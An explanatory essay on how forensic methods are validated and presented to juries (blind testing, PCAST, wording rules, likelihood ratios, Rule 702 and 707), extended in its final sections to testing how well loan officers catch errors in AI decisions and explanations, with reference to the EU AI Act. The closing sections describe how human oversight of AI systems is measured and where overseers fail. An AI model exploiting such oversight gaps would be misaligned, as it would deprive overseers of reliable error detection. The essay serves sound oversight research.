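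Convincing fake cases are hard to make. One examiner identified a test by the smell of the gun. Examiners may also recognise guns from the laboratory's own collection, so staff add their personal guns and guns that the police are about to destroy. They mark some bullets with invisible ultraviolet ink to track which gun fired them. Twelve comparisons were left out because nobody had marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. The quality division is still trying to produce bullets that look as though they have passed through a person and hit a wall. Examiners who spot a test win a gift card, and those who wrongly report a real case as a test pay the director a dollar.

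According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the Houston laboratory set up its blind tests in firearms, toxicology and fingerprints without a substantial budget increase. Small laboratories without a quality division would find them harder to copy.

Examiners spotted some of the blind tests, and in a 2025 paper Scurich and several Houston staff compared those tests with the ones that went unnoticed. Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. If so, open studies that don't count inconclusive answers as errors will make examiners look more accurate than they are in casework, where they may take more risks.

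The Houston data are not enough to support this conclusion. Only three of 11 examiners spotted tests, and nobody randomly assigned examiners to know which cases were tests. The mock cases the examiners recognized might have differed from the others in ways that also made the comparisons harder. Guyll told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data, and by March 2026 the journal that published the paper had opened an investigation into concerns about it.

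Scurich also points out that examiners estimate they call about 20% of real cases inconclusive, but in some studies they called more than 50% of comparisons inconclusive. The mix of cases could explain part of that gap. At Houston's rates, examiners behaving in the same way would call 40% of comparisons inconclusive if a fifth involved different guns, and 60% if two-thirds did.

Blind tests can also reveal errors that a black-box study would miss. CSAFE (2025) summarises blind tests in which fingerprint examiners had to search a database before making any comparison. They made no false identifications, and when the search returned the right person, they missed the match only twice. Yet they reported no match for 41% of the test prints, although the right finger was always in the database. Most of these misses must have occurred because the search did not return the right person. A study that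 gives examiners two prints to compare leaves out the search.

### Objections to PCAST's criteria

The FBI (2016) agreed in its comments that forensic science needs high standards. But the Justice Department complained on the day of publication that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), the largest prosecutors' organisation in the US, also wrote to President Obama that it had substantial concerns about the report's logic.

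In an addendum, PCAST (2017) said it had invited critics to name studies they thought it had missed. It received 26 responses and considered more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. None changed its findings, and the Justice Department eventually said it had no further studies to offer. This strongly answers the complaint about omissions, but it doesn't settle whether PCAST's criteria were right.

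Many forensic organisations thought that examiners' experience, professional standards or research on the uniqueness of fingerprints could also establish validity. PCAST answered that these are useful but do not measure how often examiners are right. Even if every fingerprint is unique, an examiner can confuse smudged prints from two different fingers.

The committee that develops US fingerprint standards compared examiners to doctors, who often have to treat patients based on experience. PCAST replied that patients consent to treatment, and that the law requires expert testimony, but not a doctor's decisions, to rest on reliable methods. Doctors also often see whether a patient recovers, while examiners rarely find out whether a match was right.

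The same committee worried that emphasizing black-box studies would take money from research into how comparison works, which might lead to objective methods. PCAST largely agreed for fingerprints, where studies had already measured accuracy. For an untested method, it said, a field could develop an objective method instead, but its examiners would have to stop testifying in the meantime.

Firearms experts defended older studies in which examiners sorted sets of bullets. In the weakest of these studies, the right gun is always among the choices, so examiners can do well by elimination, picking the closest match. PCAST found that such studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. The committee on firearms standards argued that examiners sort sets in real cases too. PCAST was not persuaded, because juries hear that a bullet came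 from a particular gun. Stephen Bunch, who had pioneered firearms studies, took a more moderate position and reanalysed one of his own studies, in which eight FBI examiners had taken part. He estimated an upper bound of 4.3%, about twice the bound from the Ames study.

### Volunteers and missing answers

Some statisticians think the newer firearms studies are still not good enough. Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 validation studies and concluded that serious flaws made them invalid.

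One of their concerns is that the participants volunteered. Better examiners may be more willing to take a test, which would make the measured error rate too low. Monson, Smith and Peters, in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, reply that research rules require consent and that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better. That is fair, but there is also no good evidence that volunteers are typical. Some people left their study before examining any samples because they realised they couldn't fit the work around their cases. The study can't show whether busy examiners make more mistakes or fewer.

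Missing answers cause a similar problem. Suppose examiners receive 1,000 different-source pairs and return answers for 800, with eight false matches. The reported rate is 1%. If the 200 skipped pairs were the hardest and examiners would have erred on 5% of them, the rate across all 1,000 would be 1.8%. Even a small number of missing answers can matter when errors are rare. The newest fingerprint study analysed 14,224 responses, although 156 examiners with 100 pairs each would have produced 15,600.

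None of this proves that firearms examiners are often wrong. Cuellar told Undark that the error rate is unknown and could be close to the published figures or very far from them. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, considers the marks on bullets useful and thinks the problem is the subjective way examiners compare them. She expects better results from high-resolution microscopes and statistical methods, but told Undark that US federal funders had cancelled grants for this kind of research in 2024.

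## Forensic reforms that separate persuasiveness from validity

A measured error rate does little to help jurors if an expert testifies that the method never fails. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an interview study, quotes a US judge who asked a firearms expert for an error rate. The expert said it was zero, because every defendant in the cases where he had testified had been convicted. If jurors convicted because they believed him, those verdicts are not evidence of his accuracy. The judge let him point out similarities on enlarged photographs and say that the bullet more likely than not came from the gun, but did not let him make a stronger claim.

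### Limits on wording

The US Justice Department has standing rules that limit what its forensic examiners may claim. *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*, a 2018 memo, introduced the rules for fingerprints, along with a framework for monitoring testimony. *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows three conclusions: source identification, source exclusion and inconclusive. Examiners may not claim a zero error rate, 100% certainty or a match "to the exclusion of all other sources". They also may not give a numerical probability without relevant data, or say "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it.

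The rules also forbid examiners from citing the number of comparisons they have performed in their careers as a direct measure of accuracy. This restriction is sensible because Koehler and colleagues found that experience impressed jurors far more than scientific testing did. But examiners may still mention the number as part of their qualifications, and jurors can infer accuracy from it.

The strongest conclusion the rules permit, source identification, still means that, in the examiner's opinion, the probability that two different fingers made the prints is so small that it is "negligible". Yet the upper confidence bound on the false identification rate was 1 in 306 in the FBI's 2011 study and 1 in 18 in Miami-Dade's. Forensic Resources' *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reporting for Fingerprints* also objects that the language goes beyond what the data support, and notes that the rules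 don't apply to state or local laboratories.

Jurors hardly react to most softer wordings of forensic conclusions. In their 2020 firearms experiments, Garrett and colleagues tested phrases that practitioners used, government bodies advised or judges had ordered, with 200 mock jurors for each version of the case. Only "cannot exclude the defendant's gun" lowered guilty verdicts.

Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, looked at one popular compromise. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) reproduces the guilty rates from one of their experiments:

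| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| Identified the defendant's gun | 47.3% |
| Marks "consistent with" the defendant's gun | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" the defendant's gun | 32.7% |

In *United States v. Shipp*, a 2019 federal case, the judge barred the examiner from naming the gun as the source but allowed the weaker phrases "consistent with" and "cannot exclude," according to Temple Law's *"Bullet" Points*. If jurors hear both phrases, "consistent with" may undo any caution that "cannot exclude" would have produced.

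As with rebuttal experts, the drop to 32.7% isn't necessarily an improvement, because the gun and the marks were the same in every version. If a match multiplies the odds by 70, "cannot exclude" badly understates the strength of the evidence.

Springer also describes a study by Cassidy Koolmees and colleagues in which mock jurors barely noticed up to five breaches of the Justice Department's wording rules. Judges, lawyers and the department's own monitors therefore have to catch such breaches.

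### Reporting the strength of the evidence

When an examiner says that evidence is "consistent with" a suspect, jurors can't tell how much the agreement should count. Many forensic scientists would rather have examiners report a likelihood ratio. Suppose a shoeprint at a burglary shows a cut in the sole, and the suspect's shoe has the same cut. Tests suggest such a cut would appear in 80% of prints from the suspect's shoe and 2% of prints from other shoes. The examiner would report that the cut is 40 times as probable if the suspect's shoe made the print as if another shoe did.

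The examiner would not report the probability that the suspect's shoe made the print, because that depends on the rest of the case. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 100, a likelihood ratio of 40 raises the probability to only 29%. The Justice Department's definition of a source identification confuses the strength of the evidence with the probability of a common source. It begins with "extremely strong support" for a common source, which describes the evidence, and ends with a negligible probability of different sources, which an examiner can't know from the prints alone.

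Numbers like these confuse many people, so some laboratories prefer a scale of words. The Association of Forensic Science Providers has proposed one, but according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the psychologist Kristy Martire found that small changes in how experts worded a conclusion greatly changed mock jurors' reactions. Words also lose detail. If a scale uses "moderate support" for any ratio from 10 to 100, and the prior odds are 1 to 100, a juror hears the same phrase whether the evidence raises the probability to 9% or to 50%.

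A more serious objection is that the number may not come from data. The shoe examiner had test results, but a fingerprint examiner who reports a ratio of 10,000 may have just turned a strong feeling into a figure. A colleague with the same feeling might have said 100. A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach a probability of 91% using the first figure and 9% using the second. A number also sounds like a measurement, so it may persuade jurors more than the examiner's plain opinion would. The Justice Department's ban on numbers without data addresses this problem, but "extremely strong support" is no better founded if it comes from the same feeling.

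Researchers can test whether reported ratios deserve belief. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* reviews a measure called Cllr, which scores ratios from comparisons with known answers:

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for different-source pairs]

A system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and a perfect system scores 0. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily: a ratio of 100 adds 0.014 for a pair from the same source but 6.66 for a pair from different sources. Examiners could also be scored on the ratios they state for test cases, which would show whose subjective judgments were reliable enough to express as numbers.

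Support for likelihood ratios is growing, according to the same review, but published Cllr values show no clear pattern and depend on the field, the analysis and the dataset. A system's good score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a system tested on another. The review recommends public benchmark datasets. The Justice Department's 2020 fingerprint rules, meanwhile, kept the three categories.

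### Controlling what the examiner knows

Careful reporting can't repair a comparison that went wrong in the laboratory. In the Madrid case, Green saw Mayfield's print and then changed five of the seven features he had originally marked. Linear sequential unmasking is meant to prevent this. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, as the Inspector General recommended after the error. The examiner also never receives facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

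An expanded version covers work other than comparing two samples. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that this version orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. For example, a handwriting expert reads the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, and a pathologist examines the body before reading about the death.

There is plenty of evidence that outside information affects examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, from 14 forensic disciplines, showing the influence of confirmation bias. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. But they might have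 changed around 11% without hearing anything, because Searston and Chin report that examiners repeat their conclusions about 89% of the time.

Some people object that context makes examiners more accurate, which may be true of the examiner's conclusion taken alone, because suspects who confess are more often guilty. But the jury will usually hear about the confession anyway. If it also swayed the examiner towards a match, jurors will count it twice without knowing.

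Context can also weaken a match as evidence. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers the amount of similarity an examiner requires to declare a match, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. For example, an examiner might declare a match for 70% of same-source pairs and 1% of different-source pairs, a likelihood ratio of 70. If photographs of a murder victim raised those rates to 80% and 4%, the examiner would identify more true matches, but the jury would hear the same report even though the ratio had fallen to 20.

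These studies give much stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the procedure fixes it. They don't measure how many false matches the procedure prevents in real cases. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet for using the procedure in casework. In a CSAFE article, Quigley-McBride was still inviting laboratories to help test how well the worksheet works.

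Some but not all crime laboratories now restrict what examiners learn about a case, and *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI Laboratory's greater use of a linear approach to the Inspector General's findings on Mayfield. Examiners also have a selfish reason to accept the restrictions, because Thompson and Scurich found that blinding protected an expert's credibility under cross-examination.

### Rule 702 and firearms testimony

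Judges can keep expert testimony from the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 admits it only if it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Before the rule was amended in 2023, many courts left doubts about these requirements to the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives this as one reason for the amendment. The rule now states that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement.

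The Department of Justice had asked the committee to delay the amendment until it could judge how well the department's wording rules were working. The mock-jury results suggest that those rules would have been a poor substitute for the amendment. A rule on wording still leaves jurors to decide whether the method is reliable, which they do badly.

*Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023) expected the amendments to bring closer scrutiny of firearms examiners. Federal appeals judges, at least, seem to have accepted the stricter reading of the rule. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) count arguably ten circuits that apply the amended rule as its drafters intended. Their count covers expert testimony in general, and they wrote for an association of defence lawyers, who benefit when courts exclude plaintiffs' experts.

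A stricter test doesn't always exclude testimony. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a federal judge relied on the amendment to make a firearms examiner's testimony conform to a US government department's standard, but still admitted the opinion. In October 2025, a federal judge in Florida also allowed match testimony in a murder trial, according to Mealey's.

State courts follow their own rules, and some have gone further. In 2023, Maryland's Supreme Court granted Kobina Abruquah a new trial because a firearms examiner had said without qualification that the crime-scene bullets came from his gun. White (2023) explains in *Limits Imposed on Ballistics Evidence by MD Supreme Court* that the court found too little support in the studies and testimony for so firm a conclusion. The trial court had considered the method generally accepted and sufficiently reliable. The ruling's effect on other convictions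 is limited. In July 2026, a Maryland appeals court held that it did not entitle another man to a new trial, because his lawyer already knew at the time of his trial that such testimony was disputed.

In Chicago, Judge Hooks barred firearms match testimony outright in Ricky Winfield's case. According to Balko's *Devil in the grooves*, Hooks was the first judge to do so. Prosecutors then asked a different judge to reconsider, arguing in *People v. Winfield* (2024) that the ban had wrongly covered some of the physical evidence too.

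In July 2025, another judge in the same county barred a match opinion in *State v. Kimberley*. The judge cited the lack of a conclusive error rate, the subjectivity of the comparison and the experiments on how jurors interpret "consistent with". If jurors treat that cautious phrase as a match, a judge who requires examiners to use it has not really limited the testimony. The *Kimberley* judge still let prosecutors show that all the cartridge cases were .40 calibre, as Stetson University notes. Jurors can understand that fact without an examiner's judgment about tiny marks, and they know that many guns share a calibre.

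*Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) calls the wider trend a "sea change", but judges still disagree. In an opinion published by New Jersey Courts, a judge refused to exclude firearms testimony in a murder case, finding that the examiners had reliably applied accepted standards. The judge also cited their extensive training, experience and credentials, which are much the same things that impress jurors. Moving the decision from the jury to a judge helps only if the judge looks at better evidence than the jury would.

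### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 covers opinions from witnesses, which leaves a gap when a machine produces the conclusion. Someone who ran a facial recognition search may testify about the result without knowing how the system works, and lawyers can't cross-examine the software. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence when a party offers it without an expert witness.

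The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw no problem yet. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, and also requires fair notice to the other side.

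Commenters disagreed about how to prove reliability. Some wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", and lets judges rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

This seems backwards if the expert can satisfy a judge by clearly explaining how the system works. A face-matching program with an elegant design can still confuse two brothers, and only tests would show how often. On a better reading, the expert must present those tests and say whether they resemble the case at hand. The draft's requirement of reliable methods supports this reading, but the presumption itself mentions only an explanation.

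Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May 2026 to keep studying it, and the committee above it agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the Advisory Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

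### A four-minute video for jurors

Since judges will go on admitting forensic testimony, some researchers have tried to help jurors judge it better. *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) tested an educational video. According to Criminal Legal News, the video lasts four minutes and explains how examiners compare patterns and which statements are appropriate under the Justice Department's guidelines.

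The researchers had 641 people watch a mock trial. A control group heard no forensic evidence, and the rest heard either high-quality or low-quality testimony about a print. Some participants saw the video before the trial, and some received special instructions after it.

Without the video, ratings of the expert and the testimony did not differ between high-quality and low-quality testimony. With it, people rated the expert who gave low-quality testimony as less credible (d = −0.52), less trustworthy (−0.67) and less knowledgeable (−0.54), and found the testimony less valid (−0.60) and less convincing (−0.41). The d values are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose we pick one person at random from those who heard the good testimony and one from those who heard the bad. If ratings follow a normal curve, a d of −0.52 means the first person would rate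 the expert as more credible about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if quality made no difference.

Some attempts to help jurors don't make them better at telling strong evidence from weak. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* tested a judge's instruction about eyewitnesses in a trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The instruction made people more doubtful but no better at distinguishing the two.

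But the video did not affect verdicts or ratings of the print evidence, and the special instructions had no effect. Jurors apparently lost some confidence in the witness but not in the match. This may be reasonable, since an examiner who overstates the case by claiming 100% certainty doesn't change how similar the two prints are.

The video also faced an easy test. A companion paper, *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023), reports that viewers gave lower ratings to testimony that broke the guidelines they had just learned. A careless examiner who has also learned the guidelines could follow them when testifying and avoid the lower ratings.

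### Telling jurors how the examiner did on tests

A test record is harder to imitate. In the experiments mentioned earlier, from *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020), mock jurors convicted less often when the examiner had made six mistakes on the past year's blind proficiency tests. The evidence was either a bite mark on a victim's arm or a fingerprint on a robber's gun.

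The second experiment added cross-examination. According to CSAFE, this significantly reduced guilty votes and ratings for the examiner with the poor record, while the examiner with a perfect record withstood it better than the others. In the 2020 firearms experiments, where jurors had no information about the examiner's record, cross-examination had no effect.

Much as with the video, test results changed opinions of the examiner but not of the evidence or the method. That is reasonable for a fingerprint, since one careless examiner doesn't discredit a field, but worrying for the bite mark, because a perfect score on a few tests can't make a method reliable when its error rates are as high as those PCAST found.

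A count of six mistakes is also a crude measure, because jurors would need to know how many tests the examiner took and whether the mistakes were false matches or missed matches. Six false matches in 60 different-source comparisons would limit the likelihood ratio of a match to 10. Six missed matches in 60 same-source comparisons would hardly affect the ratio, because the examiner would still have matched up to 90% of them.

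### Changing the testimony or changing the juror

Exclusion and sequential unmasking work before jurors hear anything. An opinion that the judge has kept out can't sway them, and a confession can't influence an examiner who never learned of it, so neither point needs testing with a mock jury. But exclusion also removes accurate testimony. In the earlier firearms example, barring all match testimony would avoid 10 false matches and lose 700 true ones. Exclusion is much easier to justify for bite marks, or for any method whose accuracy nobody has measured.

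Wording rules also change what jurors hear, but most of the tested phrases did not affect verdicts. Replacing "identified" with "consistent with" gave jurors no new information about how often such matches are wrong, so they had little reason to change their minds. A reform has to change the evidence or what jurors know about its accuracy, not just the wording.

The video and the disclosure of test results work only if jurors use what they learn. Randomised experiments support both, but the studies above provide no such support for sequential unmasking. This is partly why the weaknesses of the video and disclosure are better known. The case for disclosure is stronger because it changed verdicts as well as ratings. A judge could stop laboratories from disclosing only their good scores by refusing to admit an examiner's match without the examiner's complete test record.

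## Testing AI explanations as forensic methods are tested

A forensic laboratory can show a judge how its examiners did on tests. A bank that wants similar evidence for its loan model will usually have to run its own tests, because developers mostly measure how often a model is right, not how often loan officers catch its mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. An explanation can make an error easier or harder to notice, so the bank has to test the model, the explanation and the officer together.

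### Hiding known cases in ordinary work

The bank needs applications for which it knows the right decision. It can take the applications for loans it granted several years ago, update their dates to the present and run the model on them. A refusal is right if the applicant defaulted and wrong if they repaid. The bank doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so the results may not hold for the weakest applicants.

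The bank then mixes these files into the officers' ordinary work, much as the Houston laboratory hides mock cases among real ones. Half the officers, chosen at random, see the model's explanation with its decision, and the rest see only the decision. With 20 officers, chance could easily put the most careful ones in the same group. If the groups swap halfway through, the bank can compare each officer's decisions with and without explanations.

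The bank can also create wrong answers for the test by planting errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, starts from a verified answer, introduces one known error, and compares responses to a neutral request with responses to an explicit request to audit. The same comparison would help the bank learn whether officers miss errors because they can't see them or because they aren't looking for them. But planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own, because a planted error can clash with the text around it. When the model itself misjudges an applicant, its explanation may be built around the same misjudgment. The bank should therefore report results for the two kinds of error separately.

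The bank records whether the officer accepted the model's decision in each file, then calculates separate acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions. Officers' reported confidence can't replace these rates. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, and their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Their activity was also a poor guide to their success, because they ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

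A single accuracy score is not enough either, because explanations can make overseers more inclined to accept decisions or more inclined to reject them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of the procedure made some overseers confidently reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss errors. Cai and colleagues had found the opposite shift, towards acceptance, in AI judges assessing answers to questions about images. The bank needs both acceptance rates to see which way its officers' judgments have shifted.

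It also needs enough wrong answers. Suppose explanations raise the wrong-answer acceptance rate from 20% to 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 290

If two of every 100 files are test cases with wrong answers, the bank will need 29,000 files to collect 580 of them, which will take about six weeks at 1,000 files per working day. Hiding more test cases would be faster, but officers who keep meeting errors may start to look for them. The formula also treats every judgment as independent, so with 20 officers judging 29 wrong answers each, the bank would probably need more than 580.

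The results should include confidence bounds and a breakdown by type of loan, since officers may catch errors well in mortgages but poorly in business loans. The breakdown requires an even larger test. With 290 wrong answers, the 95% interval around an acceptance rate of 30% is about 5 points either way. If those answers are split equally among four types of loan, the interval for each type widens to about 11 points either way.

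### What the bank might find

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. The table shows possible results per 1,000 answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 675 of 900 (75%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 3.75 | 3 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 97.1% | 96.4% |
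| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 26.2% | 43.8% |

An officer's approval is weaker evidence that a decision is correct when the officer has read an explanation. Its likelihood ratio falls from 3.75 (0.75 / 0.20) to 3 (0.90 / 0.30), so prior odds of 9 to 1 rise to 27 to 1 instead of 33.75 to 1. A rejection, however, becomes stronger evidence of a mistake.

With explanations, overseers reject 135 fewer right answers but accept 10 more wrong ones. The explanations are worth showing if accepting a wrong answer is less than 13.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If a colleague spends 20 minutes on the file after each rejection, the harm from accepting a wrong answer must be equivalent to less than four and a half hours of staff time. A company that uses AI to sort customer emails would probably be well under this limit, but a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer would be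 far over it and should not show these explanations in this form.

The limit depends on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right with probability p, it is:

(0.15 × p) / (0.10 × (1 − p))

With the same acceptance rates, the limit is 148.5 for a model that is right 99% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right half the time. A model's average accuracy can therefore mislead a bank that sends its officers only the difficult files. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI was right on only 46. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people more accurate on those 46 but not meaningfully more accurate on the other 76. At that level of AI accuracy, the limit in the bank's example would be about 0.9, so explanations would be worth showing only if rejecting a right answer cost more than accepting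 a wrong one.

The bank might be able to use explanations to help officers accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. In the example, explanations make officers better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rises from 1.52 to 1.81) but also more willing to say yes (c falls from 0.08 to −0.38). Officers without explanations accept 75% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If officers with explanations became cautious enough to accept only 20% of wrong answers too, signal detection theory predicts that they would accept 83% of right answers. Two-sided explanations might achieve this, and the bank could test them in the same way.

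### Whether a well-tested system still needs explanations

A bank with good test results might consider dropping explanations. In *The opacity myth* (2022), Morrison, Basu and colleagues defend a similar position on forensic software. The paper responds to the interview study that quoted the judge and the firearms expert with the zero error rate. The interviewers in that study had told people that modern algorithms are often "black boxes" even to their developers.

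Morrison and colleagues develop such software and reply that they do understand it. They can share the data and the code and describe the algorithm exactly. They consider human judgment the opaque part because it is hard to validate and seldom validated. In their view, jurors need to know whether a system's developers validated it under conditions like those of the case and whether it worked well enough under those conditions, but they don't need to understand how it works.

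Their reply covers software that calculates likelihood ratios from measurements, and it doesn't apply to a large language model, whose developers usually can't say why it gave a particular answer. The argument for validation still applies, since it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system. Morrison and colleagues also point out that neither US Rule 702 nor the practice directions for England and Wales make explainability a consideration in admitting expert evidence. The revised draft of Rule 707 would change that for some AI evidence in US federal courts.

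Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, take nearly the opposite position on criminal cases. They argue that glass-box systems, which are designed to be fully interpretable by people, can be more accurate than black boxes, so courts can insist on them without losing accuracy. Criminal justice data contain many errors, and lawyers and judges can't detect those errors unless they can see how the system used the data. Garrett and Rudin would therefore require the government to justify using any system that people can't fully understand.

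One of Garrett and Rudin's examples supports their own case and, almost as strongly, that of Morrison and colleagues. A federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analysing DNA mixtures. Concerns about the software's accuracy came to light, and it went out of use. In 2019, a New York trial judge noted that the estimated chance of a wrong conclusion was over 50% for some samples with four or more contributors. Validation should produce estimates like this, broken down by conditions that affect accuracy, such as the number of contributors. The example mainly shows that outsiders need access to a system, whether to read its code or to test it. Garrett and Rudin also criticise New York's highest court for accepting a similar program partly because of its developer's own studies, a concern PCAST would have shared.

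The two sides differ mainly over individual cases. Suppose a risk score rates a defendant as dangerous because the file includes a burglary committed by someone with the same name. Validation might show that the score is right 90% of the time, but that wouldn't reveal that it is wrong about this defendant. If a glass-box score shows that the burglary added four points, the defendant can quickly find the mistake.

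That works because the defendant knows the facts and the four points are part of the actual calculation. A loan officer who reads a language model's paragraph about a stranger has neither advantage. For decisions based on a table of figures, a bank could use a glass-box model, and Garrett and Rudin's argument is a good reason to try one before settling for generated prose. But no glass-box model can yet do everything a large language model does, such as reading an applicant's letters. Glass-box models need testing too, because officers might read an accurate list of points and still approve more wrong decisions.

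A bank should use test results to decide whether to deploy a system and how much its officers should rely on it. The applicant still needs an explanation specific enough to check and dispute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy the provider has measured and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

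The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it, and the article sets no limit on how many wrong answers overseers may accept. A provider could report 90% accuracy for the model without knowing how its explanations affect overseers. A strict regulator might still argue that showing a system is "effectively overseen" requires measuring that effect.

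Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data governance and accuracy. A fair test of oversight should therefore use errors that got past these safeguards, because such errors are probably harder to spot than average.

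For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't forbid the second person from learning the first one's answer, though that knowledge seriously weakened the verification in the Madrid fingerprint case. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

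Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that organisations base on the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should disclose the specific data used and enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision. An explanation like that would have exposed the other man's burglary. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to the model's calculation, and a vague account of the "main elements" could leave out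 the postcode.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems put on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

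Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Article 86 still takes effect on its original date, 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027 because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The exemption for existing systems also refers to the whole regulation, so a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't yet apply to its current loan model. A court might disagree, since lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86 when they could have.

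### Where the forensic analogy weakens

Laboratory staff can fire a gun and know for certain which bullets came from it, but nobody can be as certain of the right answer when an AI system judges whether a merger will succeed or a research plan is sound. Experts can supply an answer key, but even a few errors in it can badly distort the results. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of the 1,000 answers in the bank's example. It would then list 140 answers as wrong, including 45 that are right. Officers who read explanations accept 90% of those 45, so the measured rate at which they accept wrong answers would be 49% instead of 30%. The bank's records have this problem because some people who were bad risks repay their loans anyway. Planting errors helps if someone has verified the original answers.

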